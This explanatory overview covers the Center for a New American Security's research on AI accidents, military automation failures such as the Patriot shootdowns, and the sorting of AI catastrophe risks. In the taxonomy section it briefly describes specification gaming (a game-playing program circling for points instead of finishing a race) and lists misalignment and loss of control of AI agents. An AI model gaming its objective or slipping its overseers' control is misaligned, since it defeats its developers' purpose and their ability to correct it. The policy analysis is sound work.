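# The Center for a New American Security on AI accidents, catastrophe and stability

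## What is CNAS, and how did its AI work grow?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies defense and foreign policy. It has run projects on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2017, and much of that work concerns how AI could go wrong, such as a military system that fails in the field, a commercial model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or a malfunction that one nuclear power mistakes for an attack by another. CNAS authors have proposed rules for the most capable AI models, controls on the chips that train them, stricter Pentagon testing, and agreements between rival governments on handling incidents.

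Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007 to "reclaim the pragmatic center" in the national security debate, according to its own account of its history. Its people often move in and out of government. Flournoy was under secretary of defense for policy from 2009 to 2012 and now chairs CNAS, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Michèle Flournoy*. CNAS lists former staff and board members at the Defense and State departments, the White House and the CIA, and in Congress.

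CNAS describes itself as bipartisan and says it does no lobbying. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, an entry in a directory run by a conservative research group, describes its leaders as former Democratic officials. That description omits the chief executive, Richard Fontaine, who once advised the Republican senator John McCain. The entry puts CNAS's 2024 revenue at about $14 million and reports that in 2026 the Defense Department announced limits on its ties with several Washington think tanks, including CNAS.

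CNAS researchers belong to programs, some of which cover a region (the Indo-Pacific, the transatlantic alliance, the Middle East) and others a subject, such as defense, economic security or military personnel. Most of the AI work comes out of the Technology and National Security Program, which also covers biotechnology and quantum information science (Egan, Michaels and Withers, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, 2025). The AI projects draw on several programs, so specialists on chips, China and weapons testing publish under one heading.

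CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy, and the views in a publication are solely those of its authors, according to CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions* page. "CNAS recommends" is therefore nearly always the wrong phrase, and its authors do disagree. On CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* page, an article by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, begins "An artificial intelligence arms race is coming." The reading list on CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* page includes "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory", by Paul Scharre, who is now CNAS's executive vice president and has led or joined most of its AI work.

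The rule applies to conclusions but not to the choice of topics, and when CNAS launches a project it describes the problem in its own name. Those descriptions are the closest thing CNAS has to an institutional view of AI risk, and they have changed a fair amount in nine years.

### The first projects, 2017 to 2023

CNAS opened its Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative on 25 July 2017. Scharre, then director of the Technology program, led it, and Gregory Allen, an adjunct fellow, took part. *CNAS Launches Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative* (Urwitz, 2017) is about the effect of AI on the character of conflict and the distribution of power. It does not mention accidents or safety. They appear later, on the Initiative's research agenda, where "security dimensions of AI safety" is one of five items.

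CNAS added a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security on 15 March 2018 (CNAS 2018). Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, chaired it with Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Scharre was executive director and Horowitz was research director. The members came from universities, AI labs, and companies such as BAE Systems and Cisco. One member, Shivon Zilis, worked with Neuralink and OpenAI.

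The Task Force was largely about getting AI into government. Metz (2018) reported in the New York Times article *Pentagon Wants Silicon Valley's Help on A.I.* that its goal was to explore how the federal government should embrace the technology. At the time, nobody knew whether Silicon Valley's engineers would agree to help the Pentagon. Control was also a concern, and Moore said at the launch that AI systems should leave "ultimate decision authority with the human".

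Three years later, CNAS (2021) announced new leaders for the Task Force. Sarah Sewall of IQT, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, joined Work as co-chair, and Martijn Rasser, by then head of the Technology program, became executive director. The new members included Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general. The Task Force closed in 2023, according to CNAS's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security (2018–2023)* page.

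A two-year project funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York ran alongside it, with accidents as the main concern. CNAS warns on its *Artificial Intelligence and International Stability Project* page that a "headlong rush" into AI for security could destabilize international relations or set off a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which rivals each cut testing and safeguards for fear that the other will deploy first. CNAS commissioned papers on machine learning in nuclear communications, on attacks that fool military AI, and on AI systems that learn to deceive. At least one can be dated to 2019 because its author was still waiting for OpenAI to release the full version of GPT-2, an early language model.

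In this literature, "stability" means strategic stability, a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or to escalate. In the standard example, two nuclear states can each absorb an attack and still retaliate with devastating force, so neither gains by attacking first or has to fire early for fear of losing its weapons. If one state comes to doubt that its missiles would survive, waiting becomes dangerous, and it has a reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. Its rival can work this out, and so has a reason to launch even sooner.

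Stability in this sense depends on what each side believes about its own forces and the other's. A new technology can therefore damage it even if no one intends to attack, for instance by generating a false alarm or making one side suspect that the other can find its submarines. Analysts often distinguish crisis stability (how tempting it is to shoot during a confrontation) from arms-race stability (how tempting it is to build more weapons in peacetime). The Global Security Initiative's agenda covered both.

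### From "Safety and Stability" to "Security and Stability"

On 17 August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, CNAS launched a multi-year project on AI safety and stability (CNAS 2022). It reasoned that AI systems have serious vulnerabilities and could fail in unexpected ways. It also argued that, because military competition is interactive, what one state does with such systems affects the others and could reduce stability for everyone. Scharre called the technology "powerful but brittle". The project covered catastrophic AI failures, the Defense Department's processes for making AI safe, and compute governance.

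Compute governance means using control over computing hardware to govern AI, and it rests on a quantity that comes up throughout CNAS's work. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Take a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second that manages 40 percent of its peak in practice. One such chip would need about 475 years for the job. Ten thousand of them would need a little over 17 days.

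That arithmetic is why people who want to regulate AI are drawn to compute. An algorithm fits on a memory stick, but ten thousand advanced chips are expensive and sit in a building with a large power supply, which a government has some chance of finding. Ownership is also concentrated. In their 2025 report, Egan, Michaels and Withers put the US share of the world's compute at 74.4 percent, with private companies holding almost 94 percent of that.

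The models that need the most compute are usually frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. No model stays at the frontier for long. GPT-4 was there in March 2023, when, by Egan and colleagues' figures, it could complete software tasks that take people about five minutes. GPT-5, two and a half years later, could complete tasks that take people two hours and 17 minutes, and stronger models have since overtaken it. A rule for "frontier models" therefore applies to a changing set of systems, which makes it difficult to write into law.

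CNAS has since rewritten the project's description. Set side by side, the launch text and the current page differ as follows.

| | August 2022 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | "Catastrophic AI failures", with no list of kinds | Cyber operations, biological weapons, nuclear stability, the financial sector; misalignment or loss of control of AI agents; US–China competition |
| Military AI | Better Defense Department processes for safe, secure and trusted AI | Much the same |
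| Compute | Understanding and shaping compute governance | The same, with the aim of preserving US advantage |
| China | No mention | A separate line of work on Chinese decision-making |
| Economic policy | No mention | A separate line of work on US economic security tools |
| Programs taking part | Five | Four, without Transatlantic Security |

Compute governance was one of the project's three original lines of work, and CNAS has since published a lot on chips. CNAS later added the stated aim of keeping American "advantage and leverage" over computing hardware. The launch text didn't mention an American lead and referred to improving stability "among all nations". The Technology program now places the whole project under *America's AI Leadership*, a CNAS research area whose first purpose is to secure and extend that lead.

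Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, is also new. CNAS pairs it with loss of control over agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. CNAS has used the term "loss of control" since 2018, but used it more broadly at first, for any accident, emergent effect or sabotage that removes a technology from its owner's control. The project's scope has also widened, from AI in national security applications in 2022 to the policy issues that will affect the future of AI development generally.

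The description no longer includes the word "catastrophic". It also omits two of the remedies that CNAS named in 2022: norms for responsible adoption, and confidence-building measures, which are steps such as hotlines or advance notification that lower the risk of war by mistake. These omissions don't necessarily mean that CNAS gave the subjects up. The project's reading list still includes CNAS reports on both remedies, and its work on China includes ways to reduce risks in the US–China security relationship.

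The project's title changed between early 2024 and the end of 2025. CNAS's *Sharper* (2023), a roundup of staff writing published that July, was headed "AI Safety and Stability". CNAS (2024) still linked to the project by that name on 8 February, when it announced that it had joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 organizations that the Commerce Department had set up to improve AI testing. By 18 December 2025, CNAS (2025) was hiring for an "AI Security and Stability Initiative". CNAS did not explain the change in any of these texts. The later description dropped the word "safety" but added misalignment, so the title is a poor guide to the project's contents.

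### The authors and the AI Policy Lab

A fairly small group wrote most of the relevant work. Besides Scharre and Horowitz, it includes Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, who wrote the 2018 report on militaries losing control of their own technology. Bill Drexel wrote *Catalyzing Crisis*, a primer on AI and catastrophe that CNAS released on 11 June 2024, with Caleb Withers, who studies what frontier models can do in biology and cyber operations. Janet Egan, a former official in the Australian prime minister's department, works on compute policy and the government's readiness for AI risks. Tim Fist works on chips. He is now at the Institute for Progress, another think tank, where he wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* with Saif Khan and colleagues, and he remains an adjunct at CNAS. Jacob Stokes, deputy director of the Indo-Pacific program, is the group's Asia expert.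 Josh Wallin of the Defense Program works on testing and verifying safety-critical AI, according to his Lawfare page.

Wallin's program also has its own AI project, which CNAS (2025) launched on 10 March to study how the United States and its allies could use military AI and autonomy in future wars. CNAS now has one project mostly about the risks of AI and another mostly about fighting with it, and some of the same people work in both fields.

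The newest addition is the AI Policy Lab, which opened on 10 November 2026. On its *Featured Reports* page, CNAS calls the Lab "a major expansion" of its AI work, and its *AI Policy Lab* page describes a hub that combines the technology, defense, regional and economic staff and holds workshops with industry. The older project seems to continue inside the Lab, since one of the Lab's researchers, Maria Dooling, has "AI Security and Stability" in her job title. Of the 26 people on the Lab's research team, 13 are adjuncts. The adjuncts include Egan, Fist, Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs at the AI developer Anthropic, and two veterans of the old Task Force, Shanahan and the computer scientist Lynne Parker.

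## Why did CNAS expect militaries to lose control of their own technology?

This expectation came from individual CNAS authors, mainly Richard Danzig and Paul Scharre. Danzig, a former Navy secretary, made the broader case in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He predicted that the American national security establishment would repeatedly "lose control of what it creates", using the phrase broadly enough to cover an escaped pathogen or a sabotaged weapon.

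Danzig accepted the Pentagon's reasons for wanting better technology than any potential adversary. One of the best is that a technological lead deters attack. But deterrence only works on someone who is deciding whether to attack, so it can't prevent an operator from misreading a screen. A country can therefore pull further ahead of its rivals while its risk of accidents grows.

Danzig expected those accidents because the new technologies, among them AI and synthetic biology, are complex, opaque, novel and interactive. A complex system has more possible states than anyone can test, and the people running an opaque one can't see its faults. Nobody has long experience with a novel system. How an interactive system behaves depends partly on other systems, including the enemy's. Besides accidents and sabotage, Danzig expected "emergent effects", which appear only when the parts of a system work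 together.

Other countries almost always acquire a new military technology soon after its inventor does, and Danzig thought that many of them would have lower safety standards and spend less on meeting them. As the technology spreads, there are also more systems that can interact. Among n systems there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten systems make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. The pursuit of superiority therefore tends to raise the risk of losing control for everyone, including the United States.

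Danzig conceded that nobody can reliably estimate how large this risk is. His argument gives only a direction, so a defense secretary can't use it to determine which programs are too dangerous to build.

Careful institutions have had terrible accidents. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), which drew on an interview with Danzig and other sources, gave two nuclear examples. The 1954 Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll, the largest explosion the United States ever set off, exceeded its estimated yield and exposed more than 600 people to fallout. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which detonated.

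Danzig pointed to the outbreak of war in 1914. The great powers had combined railroads, telegraphs and mass mobilization on a scale nobody had tried before, and each felt pressure to move first. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, his generals said no, because changing the mobilization plan would throw the army into chaos. The Kaiser couldn't change the system's course even though humans made every decision in it.

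### What a human in the loop can and can't do

The Pentagon usually reassures people about AI weapons by saying that a human will stay in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the machine's action before it happens. Danzig judged this safeguard to be of "little and declining benefit", mainly because the person depends on the machine for information about the battle. Pilots and ship captains rarely see the enemy directly and instead rely on a screen, where computers combine data from radar, sonar and satellites into a picture. If the computer misclassifies something, the operator sees the mistake presented as fact.

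Breaking Defense described a hypothetical cybersecurity AI that blames Russia for a North Korean attack on the US power grid. Human leaders would still have full authority over whether to retaliate, but they would be considering the wrong country. That authority helps less each year because leaders get more of their information from software and faster fighting leaves them less time to check it.

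Two years earlier, in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) had put more faith in the operator, whom he called a "natural fail-safe". He and Danzig differed partly over the operator's role. Danzig doubted that an operator would catch the machine's first mistake. Scharre agreed that the operator might well miss it, but wanted someone there to prevent the second and third.

He built his case on "damage potential", the harm that a failing system can do before a person corrects it. HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars, flies for about four and a half minutes toward a target that an operator has already picked. Harpy, a loitering weapon for the same job, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, Harpy would have many more chances to find a wrong target. A reusable drone with several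 missiles could repeat the error until it ran out of ammunition. A fleet of such drones would all have the fault because they would run the same software, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once.

Scharre's best example of a useful human check was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a warning system indicated five incoming American missiles. Petrov thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, and his reason for doubt had not come from the computer. A human check works well when the operator has such an independent reason, but Danzig complained that modern operators seldom do.

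### Normal accidents

Scharre's argument rests on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in his book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow held that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have serious accidents. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't follow. In a tightly coupled system, each failure quickly sets off the next, so nobody has time to step in. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare.

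His standard example is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. On 28 March 1979, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it. Then a pressure-relief valve opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this happened in 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Each fault was trivial and fixable, but no one had predicted that they would happen together.

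Military systems also face adversaries who are trying to make them fail. Scharre illustrated how automated systems behave among competitors with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 10 percent of its value in minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission traced the start of the crash to an automated program that made a very large sale in 20 minutes instead of several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell faster than people can react, then drove prices down.

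Other investigators disputed this account. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said he was "at least significantly responsible" for one of the conditions behind the crash. In Danzig's terms, this would make the crash partly sabotage, whereas the first account made it an emergent effect. Scharre concluded more cautiously that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

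Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices drop too fast. More than 1,000 of them tripped on a single day in August 2015. No outside body can halt a war this way, so Scharre argued that militaries would have to build their own fail-safes. Militaries also get less practice than traders. Trading programs interact every day, but Danzig told Breaking Defense that military testing can't really reproduce what an enemy will do.

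### How Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft

The best military evidence comes from the US Army's Patriot air defense system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Scharre presented what happened as a normal accident. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined the same events in *Machine Failing* (2024) and explained them differently.

The first loss began with a software error. On 23 March (Scharre gives the 24th), a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that destroys radars and a legitimate target for the battery. A separate system, identification friend or foe, lets aircraft identify themselves to friendly radars and should have exposed the mistake, but it failed. The battery needed human approval to fire, but its crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the computer's label and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

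Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired on the battery and destroyed its radar without killing anyone.

After the Tornado was shot down, the Army kept its batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, one battery's system showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Patriot radars that stood close together and tracked the same aircraft could generate false trajectories, or "ghost tracks". The operator brought the battery to "ready", apparently without realizing that it was in auto-fire mode and would therefore fire. The interceptor hit a Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot. Army investigators never established why it hit that aircraft. The jet may have been nearby when the interceptor's seeker switched on.

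By Scharre's count, the two shootdowns made up 18 percent of the Patriot's 11 engagements. Ding includes the F-16 and counts three incidents in 12. Either rate is awful, yet the chance of error in any single encounter was tiny. The Army had deployed 60 batteries, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. If each sighting carries a probability p of a shootdown, the probability of at least one in n independent sightings is

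1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With illustrative values of one in a million for p and two million for n, the chance of at least one failure is about 86 percent, so a commander should expect a failure even though it is very unlikely on any one occasion.

The formula does not explain where p comes from, but in the Tornado case much of the cause was already known. The Defense Science Board found that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and said that it "remains puzzled" why nobody had fixed it. According to Ding, operational tests had also shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the fault nor taught its operators about it. Normal accident theory explains the Tornado case poorly, though it accounts fairly well for the F/A-18C, where several odd circumstances coincided.

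### Were the accidents inevitable?

Researchers on high-reliability organizations, the traditional opponents of normal accident theory, deny that such accidents have to happen. They have studied groups that run complicated and dangerous machinery with excellent safety records, such as the crews of the US Navy's nuclear-powered carriers and submarines. They attribute these records to the organizations' habits of deferring to whoever knows most about a problem, learning from small failures, and letting front-line staff make decisions when headquarters is too far away.

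Patriot crews, by contrast, were inexperienced, and an Army investigation criticized a culture of "trusting the system without question". Better crews might have helped in the F/A-18C case, since an operator who understood the auto-fire mode would have known what "ready" meant. But in the Tornado case, veterans would still have had only a minute to act and the same bad information. Many of the operations in this research also took place outside combat, where fewer other goals compete with safety.

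Nuclear weapons offer another reason to doubt that accidents are "inevitable". Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, noted that nuclear command systems had produced a few false alarms in 50 years and that none had led to a loss. She credited this mostly to very conservative engineering. Perrow's theory is consistent with this record because it sets no date by which an accident must occur, but this is also a weakness, since no number of safe years could count against it. Both Perrow and Leveson would remove complexity from dangerous systems, though Leveson doubted that the Defense Department was willing to do so.

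Ding thinks both schools begin their analysis too late. They study what happened after a military fielded its software, while he looks at how the military bought it. Defense contractors have typically used a "waterfall" process, in which they settle the requirements first, then design, build, test and deliver the system in that order. The people who will operate the system see it near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. It can therefore have a confusing display, or a weakness that no operator had the chance to point out. Sometimes the system enters service even though everyone knows about the fault.

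He traces the Patriot's troubles to at least 1985, when Raytheon won a contract to modernize its software. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who later wrote CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), recalled an early interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already paid for it and fielded it anyway. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army Research Laboratory set out to study how alert Patriot operators were, but its review warned against blaming them too much.

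The Patriot had failed in the opposite way in February 1991, when it did not stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error made the software less precise the longer it ran. Specialists knew this and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer on that long.

Ding found much the same pattern on the USS Vincennes, the cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the plane was descending toward them when it was climbing. Years before, an engineer at RCA, the contractor, had argued for a display that showed how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without one, the crew had to work out the change by comparing readings during combat. The 153-page official report refers to the captain more than 70 times but never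 mentions RCA.

Ding tested his theory on accidents that other scholars had already used to illustrate rival theories, which makes his results more persuasive, but his sample is small and entirely American. It includes only one success, the planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, whose developers worked closely with users and made emergency fixes within 12 hours. Waterfall development was the military's normal method, so it presumably also produced many systems with good safety records, and Ding doesn't compare those with the failures.

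Ding's cases also involve conventional software. Neural networks learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and they can fail in ways that neither users nor designers would think to look for. Scharre cited an experiment in which image classifiers identified what looked like static as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Early feedback from operators would probably not have uncovered this flaw. Ding accepts that AI differs from older software, and in this respect Perrow's theory may fit future weapons better than it fit the Patriot.

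### What the Pentagon would have to change

These explanations lead to different reforms, and each has its own difficulty.

| Explanation | Main change | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Simplify and loosen systems; limit what a weapon can do before a person can stop it | Slower reactions, especially against a mass missile attack |
| High-reliability organizations | Train crews on failures; let experienced operators override procedure | Little help when crews have a minute and bad data |
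| Ding's software development theory | Involve operators from the first requirements; build and test in short cycles | Contractors and procurement officials have reasons to keep the old process |

Scharre's model for the first row was C-RAM, a system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at US bases. It automatically marks a no-fire zone around friendly aircraft, and a person verifies each target. Neither safeguard relies entirely on the other. The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons have a similar aim, which they serve through testing and review.

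The second and third rows can conflict. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. Its captain did not understand some of the automated functions in the navigation system and had got used to running it in backup mode, which removed safeguards. Letting experienced people work around the rules is dangerous if the designers have given them a system they can't understand. Ding also concedes that his own remedy, continuous software updates, may be wrong for nuclear command and control, where the stakes are very high.

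Danzig assumed that some accidents would get past all of this, so he wanted the military to shift some of its effort from preparing for attacks to planning for accidents. He also wanted designers to consider failure and recovery from the start, since the insecurity of computer networks had shown how hard it is to add control after everyone depends on a technology. Designers could, for example, build in an off switch. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, had instructions to shut down after a certain time.

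His report also reproduced a checklist by Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. Before starting a program, officials were to estimate how soon a major rival could turn the technology into a weapon. They were also to consider whether they would regret developing it if someone stole it, and how foreign intelligence services might misread the program.

In his last proposal, which he considered the most demanding, Danzig wanted the United States to help its opponents keep control of their own systems through agreed reporting, shared controls and, where possible, treaties. A pathogen or computer virus that escapes from a Russian or Chinese program could reach Americans, and no reform of Pentagon software or training would prevent the escape.

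## How could an AI failure become a national catastrophe?

The Patriot shootdowns killed three people but did not stop the invasion. A failure endangers a whole country only if everyone responsible for containing it fails to do so. In CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers tried to explain to national security officials how AI could make that more likely.

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security thought AI catastrophes were being overshadowed by debates about harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, and about whether it might wipe out humanity. Neither debate covered bioterrorism, a nationwide financial meltdown or an unintended nuclear exchange, although all three were plainly matters for security officials. People made the problem worse by using "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" interchangeably.

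### A scale based on who can cope

Drexel and Withers sorted crises by how well a state can respond. An emergency requires a local response, and a disaster requires a regional one. A catastrophe requires a response from the highest levels of government. Its effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged, and it causes large-scale loss of life or economic damage. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization.

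Disaster researchers already use a similar scale. On a Columbia Public Health podcast, one speaker called a house fire an emergency because the existing system handles it, and a tornado that forces a county to call in state help a disaster. The speaker also classed Hurricane Sandy as a disaster, but called Hurricane Katrina a catastrophe because it overwhelmed the safety net itself.

AI can make a crisis worse by enlarging the shock or by weakening the response. Drexel and Withers worried about both, and thought AI tools could degrade public information enough to make catastrophes more likely and more severe. After a chemical leak, for instance, residents who had received a dozen convincing fake alerts might ignore the real one.

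The CNAS report put catastrophe ahead of extinction partly because catastrophe was less speculative and the capabilities it required were closer to development. Many of the scenarios were also variants of dangers the government already worked on. When CNAS released the report, it said more bluntly that catastrophic risks were more likely than existential ones. Someone who accepts all this may still give extinction more weight because it would be so much worse. The case for focusing on catastrophe is mostly about what security officials can usefully work on now.

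### The four dimensions

Drexel and Withers thought the most likely AI catastrophes were hard to predict because so much depends on where people deploy the technology. They instead sorted the causes into four "dimensions of AI safety".

| Dimension | What it covers | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities | Dangers from what AI newly makes possible | Dangerous, emergent and latent capabilities |
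| Technical safety challenges | Faults in the AI system | Alignment and specification gaming; loss of control; robustness; calibration; adversarial attacks; explainability and interpretability |
| Integration into complex systems | What happens when people build AI into high-risk operations | Automation bias; operator trust; the lumberjack effect; eroded sensitivity to operations; deskilling and enfeeblement; tight coupling; emergent behavior; release and proliferation |
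| Conditions of development | The setting in which developers work | Corporate and geopolitical competition; poor safety cultures; too little safety research; social resilience; engineering memory life cycles |

A new capability can be dangerous even when the model works as built, for example if it helps a terrorist. Emergent capabilities appear unintended as developers scale a model up. Latent capabilities are present in a finished model, but nobody has yet found the prompt or extra software that brings them out. This limits what testing can prove, since a model may pass only because the testers didn't try the right prompt or software.

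Technical faults include specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of its goal but defeats its purpose. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game, and the boat circled, hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. A robust system keeps working in conditions unlike its training. A well-calibrated one is right about 90 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent confidence. In an adversarial attack, someone designs an input to fool the system. Explainability and interpretability concern whether people can find out why a system acted as it did.

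*AI Accidents*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists only three types of failure: robustness, specification and assurance. Assurance means that people can monitor and control a system while it runs.

Integration concerns the people and machinery around the AI. Automation bias is the habit of trusting a machine's output over other evidence, as the Patriot crews did. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, studied it in Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defense. They found that it can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make crucial and even obvious errors. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* goes further, treating as a myth the idea that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology itself.

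The more of a job people hand to automation, the better things go on an ordinary day and the worse people cope when the automation fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the bigger the tree, the harder it falls. People cope worse because they have lost track of the situation or are out of practice. The loss of practice is called deskilling, or enfeeblement when it happens to a whole society. Staff whose sensitivity to operations has eroded also stop noticing small signs that something is wrong.

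Perrow blamed normal accidents on tight coupling, or a lack of slack. A 2026 RAND paper applies his ideas to advanced AI, including agents.

The conditions in which AI is developed help explain why known faults go unfixed. Competition can start a race to the bottom on safety, and a company with a poor safety culture may not want to hear what its tests found. Professions also forget past failures, a pattern called "engineering memory life cycles." Engineers who lived through a famous collapse are careful, but their successors have seen only successes and reduce safety margins until there is another collapse. Deep learning took off only around 2011, so in 2024 the field had few memories of such failures. Drexel and Withers thought conditions in China made it an especially likely source of AI catastrophes.

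### How the faults combine in a market

Drexel and Withers expected most catastrophes to come from several of these problems at once. Financial trading is a good example because part of such a scenario has already happened there. The SEC blamed an automated order to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, for starting the 2010 flash crash, according to IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025). Min et al., in *Systemic failures and organizational risk*, put the fall in market value at $1 trillion, most of it in under five minutes. Many traders quickly pulled out, which left the market short of buyers and made the crash worse.

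Suppose that a dozen large funds trade with AI agents built on the same frontier model. The agents can read a news report and act on it within a second, a new capability that led the funds to buy them. Someone posts a forged report that a big bank has stopped paying its debts. The forgery is better than any the agents have processed, so they treat the report as nearly certain and sell. This technical fault combines poor robustness with poor calibration.

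Because the agents share a model, they all sell at once, and each treats the falling price as confirmation. Their human supervisors hesitate because the agents have been right for months. The few who take over are out of practice and can't tell which prices to trust. Lenders demand more collateral, so funds that never saw the report have to sell too. The fault here lies in how the firms have integrated the agents with their staff and with each other.

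The conditions of development were bad too. Every firm had planned to test its agents on forged news but dropped the test when a competitor went live. Regulators had not required the test. In real life, Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, predicted in 2023 that AI would cause a financial crisis unless regulators acted soon. *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) found that regulators had largely ignored him.

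Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, modeled a similar spiral. They looked at herding among algorithms, at human dependence on AI, and at "performative" predictions, meaning forecasts that change the prices they are forecasting. Their measure of how strongly these effects tie the market together is

r(φ) = φρβ / λ′(φ)

where φ is the share of the market that has adopted AI, ρ is how closely the algorithms' signals agree, and β is the strength of the feedback from predictions to prices. The term λ′(φ) itself shifts as adoption grows. If it stayed constant while adoption rose from 20 to 60 percent and the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6, r would be six times as large. So a common model can be a danger even when each fund's own system looks safe.

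Bad conditions also make safeguards fail together. Take three of them, say a firm's testing, its human supervisor and its trading limit, and let each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 times. But suppose that a tenth of firms cut corners, and that each safeguard fails 55 percent of the time at those firms and 5 percent of the time elsewhere. The average failure rate is still 10 percent, but the chance that all three fail is now

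0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.017

or about one in 60. An inspector who checked each safeguard separately, across the whole industry, would see no difference.

To become a catastrophe, the hypothetical crash would have to outlast the trading halts and spread to banks and payment systems, leaving the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to improvise. In 2010 the market corrected itself in a little over half an hour, as Goehmann (2025) noted in *AI and the stock market*, and exchanges now have more circuit breakers.

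### Has AI made biological attacks easier?

In June 2024 Drexel and Withers judged that deep-learning systems did not yet directly change catastrophic risk significantly in any single domain, "at least not in any obvious ways". Two months later they examined one domain, biology, closely in CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks*.

Much of the biological danger that the Center for a New American Security described exists without AI. Well-intentioned scientists have accidents, and policymakers have tended to underrate that risk. The Soviet Union ran an enormous bioweapons program, but states have had little reason to use weapons that might infect their own side. Terrorists have tried to carry out biological attacks and mostly failed because the work is difficult, though experts disagree about how difficult it still is. Some are less worried because an attack can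 go wrong at many steps and there have been no major attacks in recent decades, despite constant warnings. Others think new biotechnology is lowering the barriers.

Drexel and Withers were most concerned that general-purpose models would help small groups acquire dangerous biological agents, especially by troubleshooting failed experiments. They rated the help available in 2024 as marginal. States avoid biological weapons mainly because their effects are imprecise, but more specialized tools might one day allow an advanced state to design precise ones. Drexel and Withers called this speculative and weren't sure that scientists could ever overcome the technical obstacles.

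They considered it a "fool's errand" to predict when such risks would arrive, and named four developments to watch:

- how well general-purpose models give instructions for advanced experiments
- how far automation and cloud labs, which run experiments for remote customers, reduce the need for skill
- research on why some people are genetically more susceptible to a disease
- research on the precise engineering of viruses

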